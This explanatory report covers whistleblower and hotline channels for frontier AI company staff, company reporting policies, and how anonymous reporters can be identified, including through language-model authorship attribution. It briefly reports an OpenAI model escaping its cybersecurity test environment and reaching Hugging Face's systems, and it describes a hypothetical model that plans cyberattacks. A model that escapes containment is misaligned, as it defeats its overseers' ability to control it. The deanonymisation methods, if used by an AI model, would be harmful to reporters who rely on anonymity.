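# Confidential third-party reporting channels for AI company staff, and how long their records are kept

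## Why AI company staff may need an outside party to receive their reports

A third-party reporting channel lets workers report wrongdoing or danger they learned of through their work to someone outside the company. The worker is called the whistleblower or reporter. The outside party, called the intermediary, passes the report to people who can act on it. The intermediary may be a firm that runs hotlines for other companies, a lawyer, a non-profit or a public body. Aviation and finance had such channels long before anyone proposed them for AI.

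This section concerns staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In June 2024, some of these staff publicly asked for an outside reporting channel, after a dispute over the documents OpenAI made people sign when they left. The usual advice to tell a manager or, failing that, a regulator serves AI staff less well than most employees, because outsiders can see little of what staff see and much of what worries them is legal.

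### What staff see, and what the law covers

William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) describes long periods in which security weaknesses would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This is one former employee's account, and OpenAI says publicly that it takes security seriously. But the weaknesses he describes are a good example of a problem that is hard to see from outside the company, since no customer would have noticed them and a regulator would have had to know where to look.

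Governments can also learn of such things through safety tests before release, outside audits and incident reports, but *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) pointed out that the United States had mostly not made these mandatory. California has since imposed some transparency duties on frontier developers. Even so, a company may run a model internally for months before the public sees it, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that some of the worst dangers could arise in that period. Heavy regulation would not remove the need for insiders either. Finance has far more rules than AI, yet the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012.

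Bullock and Arnold illustrate the legal difficulty with a hypothetical case. A company trains a new model, and a routine internal test shows that, with a little coaxing, the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks capable of crippling critical infrastructure. Under pressure to keep up with its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get around, releases the model, and misdescribes the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law, though an inventive prosecutor might secure a conviction after a disaster. California's general whistleblower statute, which they considered the most important one for staff at these companies, covers only reports of lawbreaking. An employee who told a government agency about the test might therefore have no remedy if the company fired her.

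Newer statutes and bills narrow this gap without closing it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, applied the question to a real event. In July 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Had an employee foreseen this and warned a government body, they argue, it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee. (Koch founded an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so the article is advocacy, though the legal point does not depend on that.)

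Lawmakers have a reason to be cautious. Bullock and Arnold favour stronger protection, but they accept that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee take trade secrets to a competitor and call it whistleblowing.

Legal protection also comes late, because it gives employees a remedy only after their employer has retaliated against them for making a report. The employee also usually has to show why the employer acted. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not for her objections. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether her objections led to the dismissal. The main attraction of a channel that hides employees' names is that an employer cannot single out the person who made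 a report if it never learns who that was.

### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

On 17 May 2024, Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), an article about the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. Piper had seen the document, which contained a non-disclosure clause and a non-disparagement clause that barred them from criticising the company for life. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars. Secrecy agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but it is unusual for them to put pay that people have already earned at risk.

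Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he risked losing equity worth nearly $2 million.

OpenAI backed down within a week. It told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision for doing so, but said he had not known about it. Days later, Vox obtained documents that Altman and other senior executives had signed, according to Gizmodo. Altman's signature does not prove that he read the clause, but it makes his denial harder to accept. On 23 May the company wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also released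 them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual.

In July, one or more whistleblowers sent a further complaint to the SEC, alleging that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The agreements also allegedly barred staff from accepting government whistleblower awards, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024). OpenAI said it had never tried to stop anyone from going to a regulator. If the allegation is right, the consent rule would have defeated any promise of secrecy, because employees would have had to identify themselves to the company before reporting anything confidential. In a letter to Altman that August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, asked how many requests for consent OpenAI had received since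 2023 and whether it had allowed the disclosures.

The open letter came between these two episodes, on 4 June 2024. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues argued that current and former employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, and that ordinary whistleblower protections fell short "because they focus on illegal activity". Thirteen people signed, eleven of them current or former staff of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory still employed at a frontier developer.

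The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. Companies should not use contracts to forbid criticism about risk, should support a culture of open criticism, and should not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They should also provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for current and former staff to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. In return, the signatories accepted that staff should try such a process first once an adequate one existed, but said staff should remain free to take their concerns to the public until then.

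The letter's signatories did not define "verifiably" or name the independent organisation. The word most naturally means that reporters should be able to check that nobody can trace them, rather than take the company's word for it. Such a system is much harder to build than a mailbox that the company promises is anonymous. Saunders, who had signed the letter, put the request more plainly to the Senate three months later, saying that insiders should have a clear point of contact and legal protection.

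### Anonymous and confidential reports

The recipient of a confidential report knows the reporter's name and promises not to tell others, while the recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it. People often use the two words interchangeably, and a reporter who confuses them can get hurt.

If the employee who saw the cyberattack test posts an unsigned letter to the board, her report is anonymous. The board members can't reveal her name, but they also can't ask her which version of the model she meant. If she instead tells a lawyer who she is, and the lawyer writes to the board on behalf of "a member of staff", her report is confidential. The lawyer can go back to her with questions, but her safety then depends on the lawyer's discretion and on what is in the lawyer's files.

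An employee could write to the company's own reporting address, and many people start there. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign post by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first tried to settle the matter inside their organisation. AIWI expects AI staff to do the same, because research depends on open discussion. The post also quotes insiders who do not trust the official route. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation", and another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. An advocacy group selected these few remarks, so they are weak evidence of how common the distrust is.

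A stronger objection to internal channels is that they may send reports to people who are badly placed to deal with them. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Transformer pointed out that the policy's channels run through the legal team, whose job is also to defend the company. AIWI warns that at other companies, reports may go to the managers they concern, or to a personnel department that does not know what to do with them.

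Staff who go to outsiders without an agreed channel can put their jobs at risk. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said his managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.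 Korbak recalled being told that he had used "unsanctioned channels".

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so nobody outside can say who is right. The researchers say the contact was part of their work, so this is not a clear case of whistleblowing, but it does illustrate the position of staff who have no settled rule about which outsiders they may talk to. In their open letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that employees were now "unclear on where they stand".

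### Who can learn the name, stage by stage

A report passes through six stages. At intake, someone receives it, logs it and gives it a case number. At relay, someone passes it to people who can act on it. At review, they find out whether it is true and how serious it is. At reply, someone sends the reporter questions or an outcome. At storage, someone keeps the remaining records on file, including any that could identify the reporter, such as a name, a network log, a voice recording or a distinctive phrase. At deletion, whoever holds those records erases them or removes the identifying details.

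The table shows what happens to a confidential report under three typical arrangements. In each, the reporter gives her name at intake and asks that it not be passed on. Actual services differ in the details.

| Stage | In-house mailbox | Vendor's hotline | Independent intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Company staff who read the mailbox; IT administrators | The vendor's operators and technical staff | The lawyer or caseworker who takes the report |
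| Relay | Anyone to whom a colleague forwards the message | The company's case managers, if the vendor passes on the name | Nobody new, unless the reporter agrees |
| Review | Investigators, and perhaps the managers they interview | Company investigators who can guess from the details | Outside experts, if the intermediary tells them; company investigators who can guess |
| Reply | Anyone with access to the mailbox or to her work account | The vendor; the company, if she reads the reply on a work device | The intermediary; the company, if she reads the reply on a work device |
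| Storage | Company IT and lawyers; a court that orders the files | The vendor's staff; a court that orders the files | The intermediary's staff; possibly a court, depending on legal privilege |
| Deletion | IT staff, while backups survive | The vendor's staff, while its own copies or backups survive | The intermediary's staff, while its own copies or backups survive |

Across each row, the reporter's name moves further from her employer, which is the point of using an outside party. Each arrangement still requires her to trust at least one person or organisation with it, and a hotline vendor is chosen and paid by her employer. Reporting anonymously keeps her name out of intake, but people at the review stage can still guess who she is from what the report says.

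Guessing who made a report is hard to prevent because investigators need details, and details identify people. Nobody can investigate a bare claim that a model is dangerous. An investigator will want to know which model, which test, on what date, and who decided to ignore the result. Each answer shrinks the anonymity set, the group of people who could have made the report given what is known. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, of whom 40 test models for hacking ability, six saw the results of one particular run, and one objected at the meeting afterwards. A report that mentions the meeting would effectively identify that person as its author.

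Some concerns are safer to report than others simply because more people could have reported them. Hundreds of engineers could have exploited the security weaknesses that Saunders described, so a report about those weaknesses might have come from any of them. A report about a suppressed test result may have only five possible sources.

Companies do use disclosed details to look for the people who disclosed them. The inquiry that ended in the October 2026 dismissals reportedly began with a press article about the design of a new OpenAI model. The company treated the article as a leak and tried to trace its source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The three researchers deny being the source. If they are telling the truth, the search reached people who had not leaked the information in the article.

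An intermediary can ease the conflict by hearing the full report and passing on only what each step of an investigation requires. Lawyers and caseworkers can also de-identify the report by removing dates, job titles and distinctive wording. But to check a claim about one test run, someone at the company must eventually open the file for that run. Few people will have seen that file before, so whoever opens it may be able to guess who made the report.

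## Reporting hotlines that outside vendors run for AI companies

AI company staff are more likely to deal with a hotline vendor than with any other outside party. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each use one, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety twice a year. Anthropic's vendor is NAVEX, which sells a reporting system called EthicsPoint. OpenAI does not name its vendor in its policy, but its hotline and Meta's are on the same web domain, so the two companies probably use the same vendor.

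The vendor receives an employee's report and passes it to the company, whose own staff read it and decide what to do about it. This lets the employee communicate with her employer without revealing her identity.

### From the web form to the company's case manager

Suppose the employee in the earlier hypothetical, who saw a new model plan crippling cyberattacks in a test, wants to report what happened without giving her name. She can fill out the vendor's web form, which is normally on the public internet, so she can use her own phone at home and could still reach the form after leaving the company. If she would rather talk, she can usually call an operator at the vendor, who types up what she says. Either way, she answers questions about what happened, when, and who was involved. She can usually attach documents to the web form.

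When an employee finishes her report, the system issues a case number and a passcode, which replace her name from then on. She needs them to get back into the case. If she loses them, the vendor can't send new ones because it has no address for her, and she will probably have to file a new report.

When a report arrives, a case manager at the company, often someone in the compliance department, receives a notice. The case manager logs in to the vendor's system, reads the report and can ask the reporter a question, such as which version of the model she tested. She sees the question the next time she logs in and can answer it there. They can exchange messages for weeks, which makes the hotline much more useful than an unsigned letter that nobody can reply to, but the exchange stops if the reporter stops checking. OpenAI warns staff that it might be unable to investigate a report that is too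 vague, so an anonymous reporter who never logs in again may leave the company with too little detail to investigate.

The vendor's servers hold the report, the attachments, the messages and any technical traces the software records. The company sees the report's text, the attachments and the messages, but normally not the technical traces. If the reporter gave the vendor her name but asked it not to pass the name on, the company should not see her name either.

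The company pays for the hotline and decides which of its staff can open a case. Under European data protection law, the vendor normally counts as a "processor", which must handle personal data on its client's documented instructions. When the contract ends, the processor must delete or return the data, as the client chooses. The contract can still forbid the vendor to reveal who made a report, and vendors have a commercial reason to agree, since few people would use a hotline that had exposed a caller. But the reporter is not a party to the contract and usually cannot read it. An OpenAI employee who read the company's whole reporting policy would not learn the vendor's name or what OpenAI may demand from it.

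### Anthropic's policy and its revision

Anthropic published a reporting policy in December 2025, fourteen months after OpenAI published its first. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) described Anthropic as the first AI company to do this without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is a little generous, since a California law requiring large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel took effect two weeks later, although the law did not oblige Anthropic to publish its policy.

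The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic will manage the dangers of its models. Anthropic said it dealt with other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published. In the December version, staff who wanted to stay anonymous reported through NAVEX, and the report went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. A report about the officer went to Anthropic's president. This was awkward because the president, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

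Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. Staff can now begin with informal outreach or an email, and they can choose which senior person receives their report. That choice partly helps when the report is about a senior person, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still gave Anthropic 0 out of 10 on whether it has a separate channel for reports about senior executives or board members. The institute presumably doesn't count a choice among senior people as a separate channel, since its example is a direct line to a board committee.

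Anthropic guarantees anonymity only inside the reporting tool. This is honest, because an email carries its sender's name and a colleague will remember a conversation. The order in which an employee uses these channels therefore matters a great deal. If she reports through the tool first, she can still give her name later. If she first informally asks a manager about the cyberattack test and then files an anonymous report about it, the manager will have a good idea who filed it. The informal route is probably better for minor worries, since more people will use it and may get an answer the same day, but an employee who thinks she may need anonymity is safer starting with the tool.

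Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three ways for staff to report safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and a channel for potential violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Only the last is described as anonymous. The employee with the cyberattack test would probably qualify to use it, as the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks for protecting people who report the deception of outside evaluators, regulators or the public. A colleague with a concern that the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't cover would have to rely on the other policies.

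This scope can also shrink when a company weakens its commitments, because the channel accepts only breaches and fewer failures then count as breaches. Anthropic's reporting policy dates from early 2026 (the institute lists it as updated in February in one place and labels it 24 March in another). The company has kept rewriting its commitments, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. The institute criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause when dangers came too close.

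An anonymous reporter at Anthropic also has little idea how long she will wait for an answer, though she needs to know when to log back in because the company can reach her only through a passcode. The institute gave Anthropic 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 0 for updating the reporter on progress within three months. It awards no points where it has no information, so these zeros may only mean that it found no such commitments.

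### OpenAI's Integrity Line

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, is 13 pages long and replaced a three-page version from October 2024. The Future of Life Institute assessed the 13-page version for its July 2026 index.

OpenAI sorts reports into two kinds. "Misconduct" means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering people in the workplace. An "AI Safety Concern" is a good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Staff can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, Human Resources, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports orally and in writing. OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns as part of their normal work, because it says such questions need a lot of context. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, they can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line.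 An outside vendor supplies the line, but OpenAI's Compliance department manages it and receives the reports.

OpenAI says it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and will give an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. It had earlier told the Future of Life Institute, in a survey for the winter 2025 edition of the safety index, that it had no specific timelines for acknowledging reports, giving updates or resolving cases.

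However, both time limits appear in the part of the policy about misconduct. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises only that Compliance will follow up and tell an anonymous reporter when the review is over, so an employee who reports a dangerous model may have no deadline to hold the company to. The Future of Life Institute still gave OpenAI full marks for acknowledgement and feedback.

The report from the employee with the cyberattack test could count as either misconduct or a safety concern. OpenAI lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies under misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, under safety concerns. It says its review of safety concerns is not a formal investigation. If she believes someone broke the rules on purpose, she would do well to say so in the first line of her report.

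OpenAI's examples of misconduct in the same policy include using non-approved communication channels and disclosing confidential information to third parties without permission. But OpenAI tells staff that they are always free to go to a regulator, the police or Congress without notifying the company first. That list does not include independent experts who are not public authorities, such as METR. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 after a dispute about contact with such experts, and the Integrity Line would not have given the researchers a way to consult them.

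AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives a preliminary assessment of the new text. AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version with a group of whistleblowing experts and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. It found that the new version addressed eight of them "significantly or partially", including three of the five it considered critical. It singled out the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns, and the timelines as improvements. Because AIWI counts partial fixes together with more thorough ones, the figure of eight overstates how fully the new version meets the recommendations. OpenAI also told AIWI that a revision was already under way, so the changes cannot all be credited to AIWI.

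AIWI also found gaps in OpenAI's policy that affect reporters directly. The policy does not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates that California's law requires developers to send to people who report through their anonymous channels. It also does not explain how to appeal. OpenAI promises to obtain a reporter's consent before sharing her identity beyond authorised staff, but only in an appendix for the European Union.

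For these reasons, and because company policies often give employees no enforceable rights, AIWI advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious internally. In its comments on Anthropic's policy, AIWI pointed out that in 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC had documented, the victim had first reported inside the company. That figure sounds worse than it is because most whistleblowers report internally first anyway, and an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it does not know about. To judge the risk, one would need to know what share of all internal reporters suffer retaliation.

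### What the other companies have published

In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign called "Publish Your Policies", with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. *AI Companies*, the campaign's open call, distinguishes three levels of openness. At level 0, a company discloses only that it has a policy. At level 1, it publishes the policy in enough detail for outsiders to evaluate it. At level 2, it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, and how many reporters later left the company. AIWI asks every AI company to reach at least level 1.

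The best argument for publication comes from AIWI's interviews with current and former staff. Many did not know or understand their company's reporting system, and at least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on it. An employee at such a company may reveal that she is considering a report just by asking how to make one. If the policy is on a public website, she can read it at home without alerting her managers. AIWI also argues that companies lose nothing by publishing, because reporting procedures contain no trade secrets, and OpenAI's policy seems to contain nothing a competitor could use.

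When Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025, four of the six companies that AIWI tracks still had not published theirs. The table shows what each company had made public by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, and the institute's overall score for the quality of each company's policy.

| Company | What outsiders could read | Score out of 10 |
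|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No separate policy; Google's code of conduct describes reporting channels and forbids retaliation | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | A general policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct, a harassment policy and a link to the hotline; the whistleblower policy itself is internal | 4.7 |
| xAI | A statement that staff may warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety | 1.0 |
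| Mistral | A statement that it has a policy and an anonymous channel | 0.5 |

The three Chinese companies in the index did no better than Mistral. Alibaba Cloud scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

Meta told the institute that it was drafting further procedures for AI risks. Staff would be able to report, anonymously if they wished, breaches of its safety framework or a serious danger to the public. All reports would eventually reach an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. xAI had said in the winter 2025 survey that it accepted anonymous reports but its policy specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity.

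Google has been more open with the Future of Life Institute than with the public. Kulp (2025) reported in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, named the company's openness about its whistleblower policy as an improvement in December 2025. Google had told the institute in the winter survey that it acknowledged reports within seven days and gave a final outcome within 90, but in the July 2026 index it scored 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for feedback. Either Google changed its answer or the institute did not accept it, and outsiders cannot check the policy.

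Microsoft is not among the nine companies in the index, but the institute names it, with Volkswagen and Siemens, as a large company that is highly open about its internal reporting system, and says such openness includes annual statistics. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published figures on their whistleblowing cases. A large technology company could therefore readily reach level 2, but AIWI found no AI company on its list that had done so. Anthropic has, however, informally shared some information about the use of its channel in a review with METR.

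The order of the top three scores means very little. OpenAI's 0 for anonymous two-way reporting looks like a mistake, because the policy that the institute assessed describes the Integrity Line, which lets staff report anonymously and lets the company write back. The overall score appears to be the average of five category scores, so full marks on this item would lift OpenAI from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for reports about senior executives, but AIWI found no such commitment in the policy. The gap between these companies and xAI or Mistral is too large to be explained by scoring errors, but part of it reflects how little xAI and Mistral have disclosed.

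A good score also doesn't show how a company treats people who speak out. The institute called Meta's scores reasonable but "undermined" by its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

### Whether the company really cannot identify a reporter

OpenAI tells staff that if they report anonymously through the Integrity Line, "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". Metadata is information about a report other than its content, such as the internet address of the device that sent it. The claim is plausible, since a vendor can easily keep such data from a client. But it is narrower than a worried employee may think, because it covers only OpenAI's access to the metadata and not whether the vendor collects or keeps it.

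OpenAI describes its own access to metadata but does not say whether the vendor collects any. If the vendor records none, neither OpenAI nor a court can obtain it. If the vendor does keep metadata, the reporter depends on its refusal to hand the data over, which rests on a contract that OpenAI could renegotiate. A court could order the vendor to produce the data whatever the contract says. Employees have no way to tell whether the vendor keeps metadata.

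The claim also doesn't cover information OpenAI gets in other ways, such as from its own network logs or from details in the report that could identify the reporter. OpenAI's policy gives both the hotline's public address and an internal short link, and anyone who clicks an internal link is probably using a company device.

OpenAI does not forbid its investigators, in the body of the policy, from working out who wrote an anonymous report. It says it will respect a request for anonymity when someone raises a safety concern, and that a reporter may decline to meet the investigators. But in the appendix for South Korea, it says it may need to confirm the identity of people who report workplace or sexual harassment.

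To verify the claim, an outside auditor would have to examine the vendor as well as the company. The auditor would need the vendor's logging settings, a list of what each type of administrator can view or export, the contract clauses on identity, and a record of every request OpenAI had made for more data. The most convincing check would be to file test reports from known devices, then ask administrators at OpenAI and at the vendor to trace them using everything they have. If OpenAI's staff failed and the vendor's staff succeeded, the claim would be literally true, and reporters would know that their anonymity depended on the vendor. The auditor would have to repeat the test whenever the software or the contract changed.

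No frontier developer is known to have commissioned independent certification of its reporting system. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies 0 for this, though a zero may mean only that it found no information. Anthropic has committed to internal and external reviews of compliance with its reporting policy, according to AIWI, which had no details of what the reviewers would examine. They could start by submitting a test report and trying to trace it to its sender.

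## How an anonymous reporter can still be identified, and what prevents it

An employer may still be able to work out who a reporter is when she leaves her name off a report. The company's network may have recorded her visit to the reporting site, and a file she attached may contain her name. Colleagues may recognise her voice or her way of writing. The report may also describe something that only a few people saw. Most of these clues prove little alone, but an investigator can combine them.

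### How an anonymity set shrinks

Suppose the employee who saw the cyberattack test works for a company with 5,000 staff. If she reports only that the company is careless about safety, any of them could have written the report. If she mentions the test result, the possible authors narrow to the 200 people who have access to it. If she also describes the meeting where managers decided to release the model anyway, they narrow to the 25 people who were there.

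With no other evidence, an investigator should give each of the 25 people a 4% chance of being the author. Suppose he then compares the report with their old emails and finds that its wording is ten times as likely if one particular person wrote it as if any of the others did. He can update the probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking new evidence into account. Each person starts with a weight of 1, and that person's weight rises to 10. The weights now add up to 34, so the probability that she wrote the report is 10/34, or about 29%. Each of the other 24 drops to about 3%.

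The table repeats the calculation for larger groups, and for a comparison that favours one person by a factor of 100.

| People who could have written the report | Chance for each person at the start | Favoured person, factor of 10 | Favoured person, factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 25 | 4% | 29% | 81% |

A style comparison is almost useless for identifying the reporter among the whole staff, but quite damaging to her anonymity in a group of 25. In this example, the facts in the report expose her far more than her style does, because they rule out 4,975 people.

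At 29%, it is still more likely that someone else wrote the report. But an employer doesn't need proof to keep a person out of meetings or pass her over for promotion, and one that acts on a match this weak will usually punish the wrong person.

The calculation assumes that, before any clues are considered, all 25 people were equally likely to have reported. Someone who had objected at the meeting would be more likely than the others. An investigator can multiply the factors from two clues only if the clues are independent, so two comparisons that both pick up the same favourite phrase count as one clue. The author may also not be among the 25, because people talk about meetings afterwards.

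### Network logs, files and voices

A website normally receives the internet address of any device that contacts it. An employer can also log which sites people visit over its network or on devices it manages. Ordinary web encryption hides what a reporter types into a form, but usually not which site she visited or when. If a report arrives at 2:40 pm and the company's log shows only one connection to the hotline that afternoon, the investigator can use the log to identify the reporter without comparing writing styles. Email and messaging are no safer. GlobaLeaks, a project that makes free reporting software, points out that they leave traces on both the sender's and the recipient's systems.

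On 10 June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the company that operates Bologna airport €40,000 for mishandling data in its reporting system, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The airport ran the system on an outside application called WB Confidential, which sent data over an unencrypted connection, as the law firm KG Legal explained in *The first penalty for whistleblower protection*. Anyone able to monitor the connection could have read the data. The airport had not encrypted the stored data either, according to MLex's *Bologna airport, data processor aiComply get Italian GDPR fines* (2021). It had also failed to carry out the risk assessment that the GDPR requires for such sensitive data, as the privacy blog datenschutz notizen reported.

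The airport's access logs also recorded users' internet addresses and usernames, according to Whistlelink, a company that sells reporting software. Whistlelink has a commercial interest in such stories, but if it is right, anyone who could read the logs could have listed the people who had visited the reporting site. On the same day, the authority also fined the application's supplier, aiComply, for poor security and a breach of the rules for processors, according to Enforcement Tracker. A company therefore cannot pass the whole duty to its vendor, and following the client's instructions does not excuse the vendor.

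Attached files can identify a reporter through their metadata, such as an author's name or a camera's serial number. Software can remove this metadata, but it can't change the company's own record of who opened, copied or printed the file. If 200 people could open a test result and the record shows that only 12 did, attaching it to the report narrows the possible reporters from 200 to 12. GlobaLeaks' *Threat model* acknowledges that GlobaLeaks cannot protect someone whose material marks her as its "unique owner or recent viewer". An intermediary can reduce this risk by asking for a description of the file first and leaving the company's investigators to retrieve it.

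The risk of being identified by voice arises mainly on telephone hotlines. A manager who hears a recording may recognise the speaker, and voice-matching software could compare it with recordings of meetings. A hotline can avoid this by giving the company only an operator's written account. However, the vendor may still have its own recording, and a word-for-word account will preserve the caller's turns of phrase. GlobaLeaks blocks its web page from using the microphone, camera or location of the reporter's device, according to its *Application security*.

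### What language models can tell from a text

Until recently, identifying an unknown author took an expert, a short list of suspects and plenty of writing samples. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could do it without any of these. The models received one text at a time, with no web access, and had to name its author. The largest test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, compared with 22% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model that anyone can download.

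This result is worrying for AI company staff, because many of them are also machine learning researchers. The models did best on people whose writing they had probably seen in training. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 76% of the reviews when it rated itself very familiar with the person, and none when it rated itself unfamiliar. The method therefore poses little risk to an engineer who has never published anything, but a serious risk to a well-known safety researcher with a blog.

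Fable 5.2's errors were also easy to filter out. On recent public texts, it gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong with a confidence of at least 80%. An investigator could therefore ignore answers below 25% confidence and trust most of the rest, though about one in eight of those would still name the wrong person.

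Shorter texts were harder to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words. Many hotline reports are probably closer to the shorter length. Content mattered as well as style. Among public peer reviews, the model identified the reviewer in 80% of those that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the others. The study is a preprint, and it did not test workplace reports, which differ in vocabulary and purpose from all the texts it tested.

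An employer also has a list of suspects and years of their messages, which Desai and colleagues withheld from the models. The closest evidence is in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review that describes a method tested on film reviews and blogs. With one writing sample from each of ten candidates, the method picked the right author about 85% of the time. If its mistakes fell evenly on the other nine candidates, a match would multiply the odds that the named person is the author by about 51. In the group of 25, that would raise her probability from 4% to 68%. The factor is probably lower for colleagues, since they write about the same subjects in the same jargon, but the factor of 10 in the earlier example is not an exaggeration.

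Models need something to compare the text with. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) tested three downloadable models with only labels for the candidates and no writing samples. The best model chose correctly 43.3% of the time among three authors and 8.0% among fifteen, compared with 33% and 7% for guessing. An employer with an email archive would have writing samples, so these results are weak evidence of how well it could identify a reporter.

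Such a tool can help an investigator even if it only narrows the list of suspects. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models only a paper's title and abstract and asked them to divide their confidence among five possible authors. They then took the most likely names until their combined confidence reached a threshold. If a model gives the five 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, a threshold of 50% leaves two names. A company could use a similar ranking to decide whose access records to check first.

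Facts can identify a person even after their writing style has been removed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their real names. A model summarised what each user had revealed about their work, interests and background, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for each person. It correctly identified 226 of them and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers warn that people who link their accounts are easier to find than those who take care to stay hidden.

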